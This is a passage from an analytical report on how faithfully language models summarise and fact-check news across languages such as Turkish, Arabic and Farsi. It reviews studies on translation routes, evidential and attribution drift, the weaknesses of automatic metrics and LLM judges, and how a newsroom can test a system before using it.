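| Arabic, translated first | 3.53 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 3.78 |
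| Arabic, direct | 3.23 | 4.17 | 4.40 | 4.12 |

Every model scored lower in Turkish and Arabic than in English, whichever route it took. For Qwen3.5 9B, the best of the four, changing the route changed the score by less than 0.1, while the gap with English was at least 0.4. No people rated the summaries, and the judge may be less reliable in Turkish or Arabic than in English, which could account for some of the gap.

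The route mattered more for GPT OSS 20B, which lost about 0.6 points in Turkish and 0.4 in Arabic when it translated first. Yet the judge rated those Arabic summaries 4.87 for fluency, slightly higher than those from the other two routes. An editor who read only the summaries would not have known they were less accurate.

Scores were worse in Burmese, Khmer and Georgian, the study's low-resource group. With the direct route, Qwen3.5 2B averaged 3.65 for consistency in the high-resource group and 1.26 in the low-resource group. Qwen3.5 9B's average fell only from 4.57 to 4.08, so a better model removed most of the loss. The researchers illustrate the problem with the wrongly named football cup, but that summary was in Turkish, which they class as high-resource. Qwen3.5 9B also scored higher in Hungarian, a mid-resource language in their grouping, than in Turkish.

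The route can change how certain an accusation sounds, as a Korean example shows. In the article, a man denied manipulating a Wikipedia profile. The reference summary reports an accusation that he called false. With the direct route, the model wrote that suspicions had arisen. When it summarised first, it made the more serious claim that he faced an official accusation. When it translated first, it wrote that the manipulation had led to sanctions. All three versions included his denial, but in the last one he seems to be denying an established fact.

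A newspaper that printed the last version could face a libel claim. However, Ryu and colleagues present this as a single example and don't count how often each route makes such a change. The example shows that meaning can drift, but it doesn't show that translating first is the most likely cause.

The researchers also examined whether a model that takes the direct route first summarises in English internally. They looked at which words the model favoured after each of its layers, the successive stages in which it processes text. Words from the English reference summary hardly appeared at any layer. Words from the target-language summary appeared late, at about the same point as the translation, and so did invented details such as numbers and dates. The model therefore seems to summarise and translate together, which leaves no intermediate English summary for a developer to check.

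They then tried to correct Qwen3.5 2B by moving its internal numbers a tenth of the way towards those it produces when it summarises in English. Its consistency in Arabic rose from 3.23 to 3.35, still below the 3.53 it reached by translating first. Its consistency in Georgian fell from 1.34 to 1.19. A newsroom would gain more from choosing the larger model.

### Errors that people found

*An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) includes human ratings of cross-lingual summaries. "Many-to-many" means the article and the summary can each be in any of the languages covered. The study tested 18 models in English, Czech, German, French, Chinese and Ukrainian, but three graduate students checked only Chinese summaries of 100 English documents, looking for four types of factual error. The examples here are invented and assume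 an article reporting that the health minister resigned on Monday.

- A hallucination error adds an event that the article does not support, such as the prime minister thanking her.
- A particulars error gets the event right but a detail wrong, such as a resignation on Tuesday.
- A predicate error contradicts what the article reports, such as the minister refusing to resign.
- An entity error names the wrong person or thing, such as the finance minister.

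The students agreed well, with kappas between 0.73 and 0.81. The table shows how many summaries had each type of error, alongside each model's ROUGE score for word overlap across all the languages.

| Errors in 100 Chinese summaries | Hallucination | Particulars | Predicate | Entity | ROUGE-1, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 25.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 17 | 13 | 9 | 12 | 21.5 |
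| Llama 2 13B, tuned | 23 | 18 | 7 | 9 | 37.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 22.9 |
| Vicuna 13B, tuned | 17 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 38.0 |

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example tasks and responses, raised the two models' ROUGE scores far above GPT-4's, yet the tuned models made two to three times as many errors as GPT-4. After tuning, both models made more hallucination and particulars errors and fewer entity errors. With only 100 summaries, chance could explain any one of these changes, but tuning clearly did not make the summaries more accurate overall.

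Wang and colleagues suspect that the training summaries caused the problem, since people wrote them and may have added background that was not in the article, as in XL-Sum. A desk that tunes a model on its own archive should therefore first remove summaries that contain facts missing from their articles. The one clear benefit of tuning was that models wrote in the requested language more often, with the rate for Llama 2 7B rising from 81.6% to 98.7%.

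The models date from 2023, so the error rates are too high for current ones. The ratings also can't show how many errors came from translation, because nobody rated English summaries of the same documents. The four error types don't clearly cover dropped qualifiers, either. If the article says the minister has "reportedly" resigned and the summary drops that word, the event is right, no detail is wrong and nothing contradicts the source. A rater might call this a particulars error or not mark it at all.

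### How Turkish marks hearsay

In Turkish, the equivalent of "reportedly" can be a verb ending. *Bakan istifa etti* asserts that the minister resigned. *Bakan istifa etmiş*, with the ending *-miş*, presents the resignation as something the speaker heard about or inferred. Translating the second sentence as "the minister resigned" keeps the person and the event but wrongly presents the resignation as an established fact.

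Adding "reportedly" is not always right either. If a journalist wrote *etmiş* after finding the minister's office empty, "reportedly" would refer to a report that does not exist. "The minister has apparently resigned" covers both hearsay and inference. English "resigned" doesn't show how the writer knows, so a model translating it into Turkish has to choose an ending and may add certainty or doubt that the source did not express.

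The choice of ending depends on more than what the speaker saw. In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) tested whether it also depends on how much the speaker trusts the source. They asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's text message, the water ...", along with others that cited a less reliable source, such as the lady next door. The speaker had the news second-hand in both cases, so a strict rule based on what the speaker saw would require -mIş throughout.

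People used -DI more often when the source was trustworthy. Ten language models then completed a larger set of 200 sentences. In some runs the models wrote the missing word, and in others they chose between two forms of the same verb. The table leaves out answers that used neither ending.

| Share of answers with -DI | Trusted source | Doubtful source | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, own word | 67.7% | 51.8% | 15.9 |
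| Gemma 3 27B, own word | 98.5% | 88.9% | 9.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, choice of two | 78.9% | 66.3% | 12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B tuned for Turkish, own word | 98.8% | 91.9% | 6.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B tuned for Turkish, choice of two | 60.0% | 44.0% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, choice of two | 81.0% | 77.0% | 4.0 |
| WiroAI 8B, own word | 91.5% | 95.2% | −3.7 |
| WiroAI 8B, choice of two | 15.2% | 11.0% | 4.2 |

Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that models do not reliably share people's sensitivity to the source. That conclusion is fair for most of the ten models. WiroAI, for instance, almost always used -DI in one format and rarely chose it in the other, so the format affected its answers far more than the source did. Some models, including one built for Turkish, gave few or no usable answers when they had to supply the word.

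The gap between people and the best models is smaller than the paper's conclusion suggests. When choosing between -DI and -mIş, Gemma 2 9B responded to whether the source was trusted as strongly as people did, although this could be luck with only 200 sentences and ten models. The researchers describe most models' accuracy as near chance, counting -DI as correct for trusted sources and -mIş for doubtful ones. By that standard, Gemma 2 9B and the native speakers were both right 58.0% of the time.

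Models often used -DI for doubtful sources when they wrote the word themselves, which is the more worrying result for a newsroom. Gemma 3 27B did so for 89% of these sources, compared with 52% for people. A summariser that did this would present gossip as fact. However, the settings exaggerate the difference. Each model was set to give its most likely answer almost every time, so even a slight tendency towards -DI would look nearly absolute. The experiment also didn't involve translation or test any leading models.

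Turkish also has whole verbs and phrases that show the basis for a statement. *Tense, aspect and mood based event extraction for situation analysis* (2020) lists many of them for a program that extracts events from text. For example, *belirtti* ("stated") marks hearsay, *anlaşıldı* ("turned out") marks an inference and *ihtimali var* ("is likely") marks a probability. These verbs usually come at the end of the sentence. In *Bakanın istifa ettiği belirtildi* ("It was stated that the minister had resigned"), only the last word shows that the resignation is someone's statement. If a summariser drops that word, the summary presents the resignation as fact.

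### Who said it: attribution in Arabic

Arabic has no verb ending like -mIş, so writers mark hearsay mainly with reporting verbs and phrases. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) describes what happens when software drops them. For example, a company report may say that management attributed a fall in profit to higher costs. If a system keeps only "higher costs caused declining profit", it presents management's explanation as an established cause. Profit may have fallen and costs may have risen, but the link between them is only management's opinion.

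A fact-checker also has to treat the two versions as different claims. The company's report is enough to check the original, but checking the shortened version requires working out why profits fell.

A translation can also keep the reporting verb but change its force. Arabic news reports often use *akkada* when a politician insists on something. Dictionaries also translate it as "confirmed", but "the minister confirmed that the water is safe" suggests to an English reader that the water is safe. "The minister insisted" does not imply this. The verb *zaʿama* often means "alleged" and implies that the writer doubts the claim. Translating it as "said" removes that implication.

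Arabic spelling adds another difficulty because ordinary text leaves out short vowels. The same three letters, q-t-l, spell both *qatala* ("he killed") and *qutila* ("he was killed"), so readers may need context to tell whether a soldier in a headline was the killer or the victim. A summary that translates only the headline may confuse the two. These examples show what can go wrong in Arabic, but no study discussed here measures how often current models make such mistakes.

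### When scores rank translations in the wrong order

A newsroom might hope to detect changes in meaning with automatic scores. Lai and Li (2026), in *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, compared such scores with human ratings of news translation. They had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese, using four kinds of prompt. The first only asked for a translation, the second told the model to act as an expert translator, the third described where the text had appeared, and the fourth combined the second and third in a brief that also gave the purpose and audience. They wrote each prompt in three languages, which produced 48 translations in total.

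BLEU, a common automatic score, measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a professional one. Two bilingual translators also marked errors, and each error reduced a score that started at 10:

score = 10 − 0.1 × minor errors − 0.3 × medium errors − 0.5 × major errors

| Prompt | BLEU | Human score | All errors | Mistranslations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 48.8 | 7.84 | 95 | 0 |
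| Place of publication | 48.4 | 8.30 | 84 | 3 |
| Expert role | 48.3 | 8.35 | 89 | 3 |
| Full brief | 46.6 | 8.66 | 78 | 3 |

BLEU and the human score ranked the four prompts in opposite orders. Lai and Li explain that BLEU compared each version with only one professional translation. A version that reads more like a Chinese editorial may be better and still share fewer characters with that translation.

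The human score is also a poor measure of drift. Of the 346 errors, 267 concerned style and nine were mistranslations. All nine came from the prompts that people preferred, while the plain request produced clumsier Chinese but no mistranslations. The difference is too small to show that a longer brief harms accuracy, especially as the mistranslations fall into groups of three, and each group could be one mistake repeated in three prompt languages.

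A single total can also hide a serious error. A translation that loses "allegedly", which counts as one major error, but is otherwise perfect scores 9.5, while one that keeps the meaning but has six small punctuation errors scores 9.4. An editor should therefore ask for a separate count of errors in meaning.

GPT-5.2 made few such errors when translating between these two major languages. At least 39 of the 48 translations had none, although each editorial was around 550 words long. The sample is small, and the two translators' original ratings no longer exist, so we cannot check how well they agreed. Full translations also do not test what a model leaves out of a summary.

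### What to check in a translated summary

Negation seems an obvious risk in Turkish, where *istifa etti* ("resigned") and *istifa etmedi* ("did not resign") differ by one syllable. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) found that this made negation hard for translation systems at the time, although outright contradictions were rare even then. Newer models handle simple cases well. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026), six small open models kept plain negation in at least 97% of translations from English and at least 93% into English. The test did not cover Turkish, words such as "never" and "nothing", or sentences in which it was unclear what the negation applied to. Phrases such as "not all" and "failed to prevent" therefore deserve an editor's closest attention.

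Numbers are a risk because Turkish, like French, can write two thousand as 2.000 and writes one and a half as 1,5. Names are difficult in Arabic because the script has no capital letters and many names are also ordinary words, such as *Saʿīd*, which means "happy". The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it", so a translation may give a person the wrong gender.

Loaded terms need an editor's decision as well as a correct translation. Many Arabic outlets call people killed in a conflict *shahīd*, and Turkish ones use the related word *şehit* for fallen soldiers. "Martyr" may make an English-language newspaper appear to endorse the term, while "killed" hides the source's point of view. Quoting the word and naming who used it avoids both problems. Legal terms also carry a judgement. In Turkish, *gözaltı* is police detention and *tutuklama* is jailing by a court before trial, but English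 reports often call both "arrest".

The checks below work for all three routes. Someone who reads both languages should compare the summary with the original article rather than with an intermediate English version, which may already contain the error.

| What can drift | In the source | In the summary | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The minister has apparently resigned (*istifa etmiş*) | The minister resigned | Does the summary sound more certain than the source? |
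| Attribution | The company blames higher costs for its loss | Higher costs caused the loss | Whose statement is this, and does the summary name them? |
| Negation | Not all the schools reopened | The schools did not reopen | What exactly does the "not" apply to? |
| Numbers | 2.000 people (Turkish notation) | Two people | Are the amount, unit and date the same? |
| Names | The minister, Ayşe Yılmaz, and her deputy | The minister and his deputy | Is each person the right one, in the right role? |
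| Loaded terms | Police detained the journalist (*gözaltı*) | A court jailed the journalist | Has a word become stronger, weaker or more partisan? |

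## Whether tests and automatic judges can be trusted outside English

Few research groups can pay bilingual readers to check thousands of verdicts and summaries, so most comparisons between languages depend on translated tests and automatic scores. When a test or a score works less well in one language, the model appears worse in that language even if it isn't.

### Translation and scoring errors in a mathematics test

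The best-documented case is the school mathematics test that Peter and colleagues corrected. They suspected the test because models from different developers all did badly on it in French and fairly well in Russian, and so many models were unlikely to share a weakness in French.

The researchers also measured the effect of each correction separately. The table gives the results for two of the largest gaps.

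| Gap with English, in points | GPT-5 in French | Gemma 3 27B in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 17.6 | 53.2 |
| Only the scoring corrected | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| Only the questions corrected | 11.6 | 56.0 |
| Both corrected | 1.2 | 8.8 |

For GPT-5 in French, the scoring mattered somewhat more than the translations. Gemma often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, which the scoring program marked as wrong, so better questions alone could not help it.

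To find bad translations, Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most of the strong models failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated these again, and the researchers repeated the process if the models still failed. This method misses errors that don't lower scores. One translation had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", but most models answered as if it said "Tuesday", and the researchers noticed the mistake only when they read the question. The method could also replace a correct translation that was hard for the models, which would hide a real gap. The scoring correction doesn't have this weakness, and it alone removed 10 of the 17.6 points.

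### Whether fact-checking tests have the same faults

Fact-checking tests are vulnerable to the same translation errors and scoring faults when they use translated claims and a program to read the verdicts. A scoring fault has already occurred in Arabic, where Mistral Nemo often replied in Arabic when asked for an English label. Translation errors may do more harm in fact-checking than in mathematics, because losing one "not" can turn a false claim into a true one.

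Suppose a share *f* of the translated claims have had their meaning reversed, and a model judges a share *a* of claims correctly as they are worded. Its measured accuracy is then:

measured accuracy = (1 − f) × a + f × (1 − a)

If the model is right 90% of the time and the translator reversed the meaning of 5% of the claims, its measured accuracy is 86%. That four-point drop is about as large as many of the gaps researchers report between English and Arabic.

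Such errors are also harder to find in a fact-checking test. Strong models solve nearly all school mathematics problems, so when several of them fail one, the problem itself may be faulty. The same models fail many fact-checking items that have no errors, so their failures are a weaker sign of a faulty item. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs systems that already do well on the task.

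The general lesson therefore applies to fact-checking too. But nobody has repaired a multilingual fact-checking test in this way, so it is unknown how much of the gap in verdicts would disappear.

### Word-overlap scores

ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary, works badly when one word carries the meaning of several. The Turkish word *hastanelerinden* can mean "from its hospitals", while *hastanelerden* means "from hospitals". If the reference has the first and the summary has the second, ROUGE finds no match. The English phrases share two words, so they would score 0.8 out of 1.

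Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, measured how well such scores agree with human ratings in eight languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro summarised 400 articles per language, mostly from XL-Sum. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 4 for coherence (whether it is grammatical and readable) and completeness (whether it covers the main ideas).

The table shows correlations with those ratings. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and a negative figure means summaries with higher scores tended to get lower human ratings. COMET is a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation.

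| Correlation with human ratings | ROUGE, coherence | ROUGE, completeness | COMET, coherence | COMET, completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Arabic | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Hebrew | −0.31 | −0.23 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Mondshine and colleagues group Arabic and Hebrew together because both fuse several pieces of meaning into a word. For this group, they report a correlation of −0.25 between ROUGE and coherence. The separate figures for each language show that the negative result comes from Hebrew alone. The Hebrew ratings look doubtful because their published standard deviation of 1.1 around an average of 3.8 is impossible on a scale from 1 to 4.

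ROUGE correlates with coherence more strongly in Turkish than in the other seven languages, despite Turkish's long words. The test's design may explain this. To get a wider range of ratings, the researchers damaged a third of the summaries, in some cases by replacing words with their dictionary forms. In Turkish, this strips off the suffixes, which makes a summary hard to read and reduces the number of matching words.

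Even so, the correlations are low. Squaring them shows that ROUGE in Turkish accounts for 11% of the variation in human ratings of coherence and less than 1% for completeness. The raters did not agree well with each other in Arabic or Turkish, which limits how closely any score could match their ratings. English was not among the eight languages, so the study can't show that ROUGE works worse outside English.

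Splitting words into smaller pieces before counting matches raised the correlation between one version of ROUGE and coherence from −0.26 to 0.46 in Hebrew, but only from 0.06 to 0.09 in Arabic. In Turkish the correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.28. Mondshine and colleagues recommend switching to trained measures such as COMET, but in Turkish COMET did worse than ROUGE on coherence and hardly better on completeness.

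Neither rating measures faithfulness. If a summary states that a fire killed twelve workers and the reference states that the fire injured twelve workers, the two share nearly all their words, so the summary would get a high ROUGE score.

### Recognising planted errors

An LLM judge can assess meaning as well as wording. In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a skill that a judge needs, recognising what is wrong with a text. They used Google Translate to translate human-written summaries of English dialogues into Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, and native speakers discarded the bad translations.

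GPT-4o then planted one error in each summary by changing a name, changing a relation such as cause or time order, or adding an unsupported statement. Fourteen models received the original and altered versions and had to name the type of error.

| GPT-4o, share of errors named correctly | English | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 80.2% | 76.0% | 75.1% | 71.6% |
| Changed name | 90.1% | 87.2% | 86.3% | 82.0% |
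| Changed relation | 79.0% | 75.6% | 74.6% | 71.1% |
| Added statement | 67.6% | 64.1% | 62.1% | 59.8% |

The type of error mattered much more than the language. Even in English, GPT-4o missed about a third of the added statements, and invented statements are the errors that can do a newsroom the most harm.

GPT-4o had the highest score of the 14 models, perhaps because it had also inserted the errors. That advantage does not explain the differences between languages, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar pattern. It scored 76.8% in English, 72.5% in Arabic and 71.2% in Turkish.

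However, every model scored 4.0 to 4.7 points lower on summaries in Arabic than in English, including Mistral 7B, which scored only 56.1% in English. If poor Arabic were the cause, the weaker models should have lost more. The similar losses suggest that the Arabic items themselves are harder, just as the shared weakness in French pointed to faults in the mathematics test.

The human annotators' lower agreement outside English supports this suspicion. Their kappa for the error types was 0.83 in English, 0.79 in Arabic, 0.76 in Turkish and 0.74 in Hindi, the same order as the models' scores. The right label may therefore have been less clear in the translated summaries. In Turkish and Hindi, GPT-4o also produced many ungrammatical changes when it altered relations, which the annotators discarded.

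Unlike in a newsroom, the models were told that each summary contained an error and were given the correct version. A random guess would have been right about a third of the time. The summaries also described conversations, which differ from news articles in length, style and number of named people. The results show how well models classify a known error, but not how often they would notice one in a Turkish news summary.

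### Two judges of the same Bengali summaries

When a model has to find errors by itself, the result can depend heavily on which model is used. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same 1,000 Bengali summaries, all written by a small model. GPT-5.2 flagged hallucinations in 0% of them and gave an average faithfulness score of 9.64 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged hallucinations in 25.5% and gave an average of 7.82.

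Five people then checked 200 of the summaries without knowing which judge had given which result. The two judges had agreed on half of these and disagreed on the other half.

| Agreement with the human raters | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the judges had agreed | 91% | 95% |
| Where the judges had disagreed | 38% | 84% |
| On whether a summary contained a hallucination | 41% | 82% |

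GPT-5.2 had flagged nothing in the summaries compared, so the last row implies that the human raters found hallucinations in 59% of them. This is not an estimate for all 1,000 summaries, because the sample deliberately included many disputed cases. The raters also co-wrote the study. Still, they sided with Claude so much more often that GPT-5.2 was almost certainly too lenient.

The study did not repeat the comparison in English, so GPT-5.2 may be just as lenient there. But if GPT-5.2 had been the only judge, the small model would have appeared never to invent anything in Bengali.

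### Automatic raters in English and Farsi

A Mozilla project by Pakzad and Nissani, *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, tested whether automatic raters treat English and Farsi alike. Three models answered 30 questions about asylum in both languages, and three raters scored the answers against written rules on accuracy, safety, tone and other qualities. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Farsi, also scored the answers. The table compares her scores with those of FlowJudge, an automatic rater that uses a scale of 1 to 5. FlowJudge's scores are averages of two runs, one with the rules in English and one with the rules in Farsi.

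| Average mark, out of 5 | Human, English answers | Human, Farsi answers | FlowJudge, English answers | FlowJudge, Farsi answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.36 | 4.60 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.53 | 4.74 |

The human rater gave all three models lower marks in Farsi. FlowJudge gave two of them higher marks in Farsi, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the weakness.

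The language of the rules also mattered. When the same rules were in Farsi instead of English, Glider, another rater with a five-point scale, changed its mark by at least two points on 22 to 32 of each model's 60 answers. GPT-5 Nano, which could only pass or fail an answer, reversed its decision in 10% to 21% of cases. The researchers ran Glider only once, so some of its changes may be random. FlowJudge's marks hardly changed, but it gave high marks to almost everything.

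The raters also invented content in their explanations, more often when Farsi was involved. Glider criticised an answer for misusing names and terms that did not appear in it. FlowJudge criticised another for discouraging a user from seeking medical help, which the answer had not done.

None of the raters could search the web, so they had no source to check facts against in any language, yet they confidently approved or rejected factual claims. One question asked how long an Iranian in Milan had to appeal against a rejected asylum claim. The models gave conflicting deadlines of around 15 and 30 days, but FlowJudge still rated answers as factual.

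The project used only 30 questions and one human rater, too few to give reliable error rates for Farsi. It also tested compliance with rules, a broader and vaguer task than checking a summary against its article.

### Training a judge on synthetic summaries

Researchers have tried to improve judges without paying people to label examples in every language. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) describes STEMF, a method that trains a judge on examples written by a model.

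The model summarises an article, rewrites the article to contradict the original, and summarises the rewritten version. Sentences from the first summary are expected to be faithful to the original article, and sentences from the second unfaithful. The judge then assesses each sentence and explains its decision. The researchers keep only the assessments that match the expected answer, train the judge on them and repeat the process for several rounds.

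They measured the results with balanced accuracy, which gives faithful and unfaithful text equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of faithful items accepted + share of unfaithful items rejected) / 2

A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. The Arabic figures below come from news summaries and the others come from answers to questions, so the columns are not directly comparable.

| Balanced accuracy | English | Hindi | Arabic | Average of all tests |
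|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.6% | 57.5% | 64.2% | 65.1% |
| The same, with STEMF | 77.8% | 81.3% | 72.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.3% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| The same, with STEMF | 78.4% | 81.4% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, not trained as a judge | 79.6% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 80.0% |

Training brought the weaker model up to about the level of the stronger one, but Gemma did not improve in Arabic. A much larger model with no special training did better in Arabic than either trained judge. Alfano and colleagues did not test Turkish.

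Training only on English examples gave the best results across all the test languages, with an average gain of 7.8 points compared with 6.2 for a mixture of languages. A desk may therefore not need to create Arabic examples to get a better Arabic judge. Translating the material into English before judging it worked less well. For Gemma, translation lowered balanced accuracy by 1.8 to 5.4 points in French, German and Spanish, and raised it by 1.4 points in Hindi.

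A balanced accuracy of 73% is still too low for measuring rare errors. Suppose 5% of sentences in Arabic summaries are unfaithful, and the judge correctly classifies 73% of both faithful and unfaithful sentences. Out of 1,000 sentences, it would correctly flag about 37 and wrongly flag about 257, so about 29% would appear unfaithful. If 5% of sentences in the English summaries were also unfaithful, but the English judge was 78% accurate on both kinds, about 25% would appear unfaithful. The gap of more than four points would come entirely from the difference in the judge's accuracy.

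### Splitting the judgement into small questions

Another approach replaces the single question "Is this summary faithful?" with many narrower ones. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a model list the qualities that matter, such as accuracy and consistency, and write English questions about each. The judge answers each question with a mark from 1 to 10, and a program averages the marks for each quality. A small neural network, trained on human labels for English texts, turns those averages into a verdict. The researchers used the same questions and network in every language.

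The table shows the results for news summaries, with Qwen3 235B as the judge.

| Balanced accuracy | One question | Many small questions |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| French | 74.3% | 82.4% |
| Swahili | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Thai | 72.6% | 75.1% |
| Arabic | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Hindi | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Burmese | 70.2% | 67.7% |
| Amharic | 54.7% | 64.7% |

The method helped in every language except Burmese. Sheth and colleagues suggest that the English questions may fit Burmese less well, but have not established the cause. In Arabic, an existing method that also uses a checklist reached 73.4%, so most of the gain there may come from using any checklist, rather than this one in particular.

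The small questions improved the judge but did not make comparisons between languages fairer. The judge did better in Spanish than in Arabic, and that gap grew from 8.2 points to 10.9. In Amharic, it was still too weak for a count of hallucinations to mean much.

The better results also cost more, because the judge needs a separate request for each quality of a summary. Asking about them all in one request is cheaper but less accurate. A desk without labelled English examples could let the judge combine its own answers, which lowered the average for summaries only slightly, from 74.9% to 74.3%.

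### Marking unsupported words in Turkish

Seeing which words in a summary lack support would be more useful to an editor than a single score. In *Turk-LettuceDetect*, Taş, El Huseyni and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to label each token of a generated Turkish text as supported or unsupported by the source.

The training data came from RAGTruth, an English collection of text by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 in which people had marked unsupported passages. Gemma 3 27B translated it into Turkish. Tags around the marked passages let the researchers find them in the translation.

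| Best overall detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Text written from data | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| News summaries | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| All test items | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The recall of 0.57 for summaries is worse than it looks. The recall figures match another published measure, AUROC, to the last decimal, so they appear to average the recall for supported tokens with the recall for unsupported ones. If so, a detector that marked nothing would have a recall of 0.50, which is only slightly lower. A detector that never marked a supported token by mistake would reach 0.57 by finding about one unsupported token in seven.

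Taş and colleagues also tried general language models, including GPT-4.1. Some had recall as high as 0.99 but low precision. An editor would therefore have to choose between a detector that misses most problems in summaries and one that raises many false alarms.

Translation can also change how certain a statement is. One English summary in the collection reports research showing that Anne Frank and her sister "likely died" a month earlier than people had believed. The Turkish version says only that they may have died then. Such a change can make a supported passage unsupported, or the reverse, while the label stays the same.

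The errors in the data were also made by models writing English. A detector trained on them therefore gets no examples of the errors models make when writing Turkish, such as dropping the hearsay ending *-miş*. The test items came from the same translated collection, so even a high score would not show how well the detector works on summaries that a model writes directly in Turkish.

A larger collection avoids translation but relies on a model for its labels. For *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions from Wikipedia in 14 languages and mark the unsupported parts of other models' answers. Small models trained on these labels outperformed the other detectors the researchers tried. But detectors trained this way learn to imitate GPT-4o, so if GPT-4o overlooks more errors in one language than in another, they probably will too, and a test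 with labels from GPT-4o would not reveal the problem.

### What faulty measurements mean for the three explanations

These results support the small-gap view the most. The corrected mathematics test shows that faulty translations and scoring can produce a large gap by themselves, and the even losses in Halluverse-M3 suggest that something similar happened there. But faulty measurement does not prove the view's other claim, that leading models do almost as well in other languages. It can also hide weaknesses, as when FlowJudge missed one in Farsi that a human reader found.

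The judges are language models too, and their results give some support to the training view. Sheth and colleagues' judge was much more accurate in Spanish than in Amharic, which has far less digital text. But it also did better in Swahili than in Arabic, which has more digital text, and the summaries differed between languages, which makes the results harder to compare.

These tests give little support to the evidence view, because most of them supplied the source text or the correct version. For Arabic and Turkish, a gap of four or five points measured only with translated items or an automatic judge is too small to support any of the three views until bilingual readers have checked a sample.

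## Testing and correcting a system before a newsroom uses it

A newsroom can test whether a system is reliable in its own language by having its journalists check a sample of the system's output. The test only has to show whether the system does a particular job well enough, not explain why performance differs between languages.

### Defining the task and the harmful errors

The desk should be able to state the task in one sentence, such as "write a three-sentence Turkish summary of this Arabic agency report for an editor to check". "Help with fact-checking" is too broad, because a system may be good at finding old fact-checks but bad at judging whether a claim is true.

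Next, the desk lists the errors that would do harm. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) is a useful starting point because it describes 38 kinds of failure, with examples that broadcasters found in assistants' answers to news questions. In one, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian news site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. This error is a particular risk in languages with few online sources, where a search often finds nothing.

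None of the toolkit's examples come from Arabic or Turkish answers, so a desk should add ways that translation changes meaning, such as dropping the Turkish ending *-miş*. It should then cut the list to five or six error types, because most of the 40 categories would stay empty in a test of a few hundred items. For verdicts, it should count false claims labelled true separately from true claims labelled false, since the two mistakes have different consequences.

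Raters also need a rule for judging how serious an error is. In their study of AI assistants, the EBU and BBC called an inaccuracy minor if it would not materially mislead the reader and significant if it could. By that rule, a misspelt first name is usually minor, while a rumour presented as fact is significant. The desk should decide before the test how many significant errors it will accept, because afterwards it may be tempted to accept whatever number it finds.

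### Collecting items the model cannot have seen

Test items should be newer than the model's training data. The desk should draw them from its ordinary work, such as by taking every tenth agency report, because journalists who choose by hand tend to pick the interesting ones. The sample also needs enough true claims and, for Arabic, enough posts in dialect to score each group separately.

If the system can search the web, it may find the desk's own published verdict, even for a recent claim. The desk should therefore run each claim on the day it arrives and save the answer until its journalists have finished their own check. A second run some weeks after publication shows whether the system finds and uses the fact-check. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several chatbots had repeated misinformation both before and after it wrote about the claims.

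To compare the system's performance in Turkish and English, a bilingual journalist translates the Turkish items into English, and a colleague checks that no translation has reversed a meaning. Translators tend to clear up awkward sentences, which could make the English version easier to summarise. Using English originals for half the items and translating them into Turkish would balance this out.

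The English set doubles the work, and a desk needs it only to learn whether language is the problem. A desk that only wants to know whether the Turkish summaries are good enough can leave it out.

### Rating the outputs

Two native-speaking journalists rate every output independently, without knowing which system or version produced it. If the test includes English, the same two people should rate both languages, since a stricter rater for one language would create a false gap in scores.

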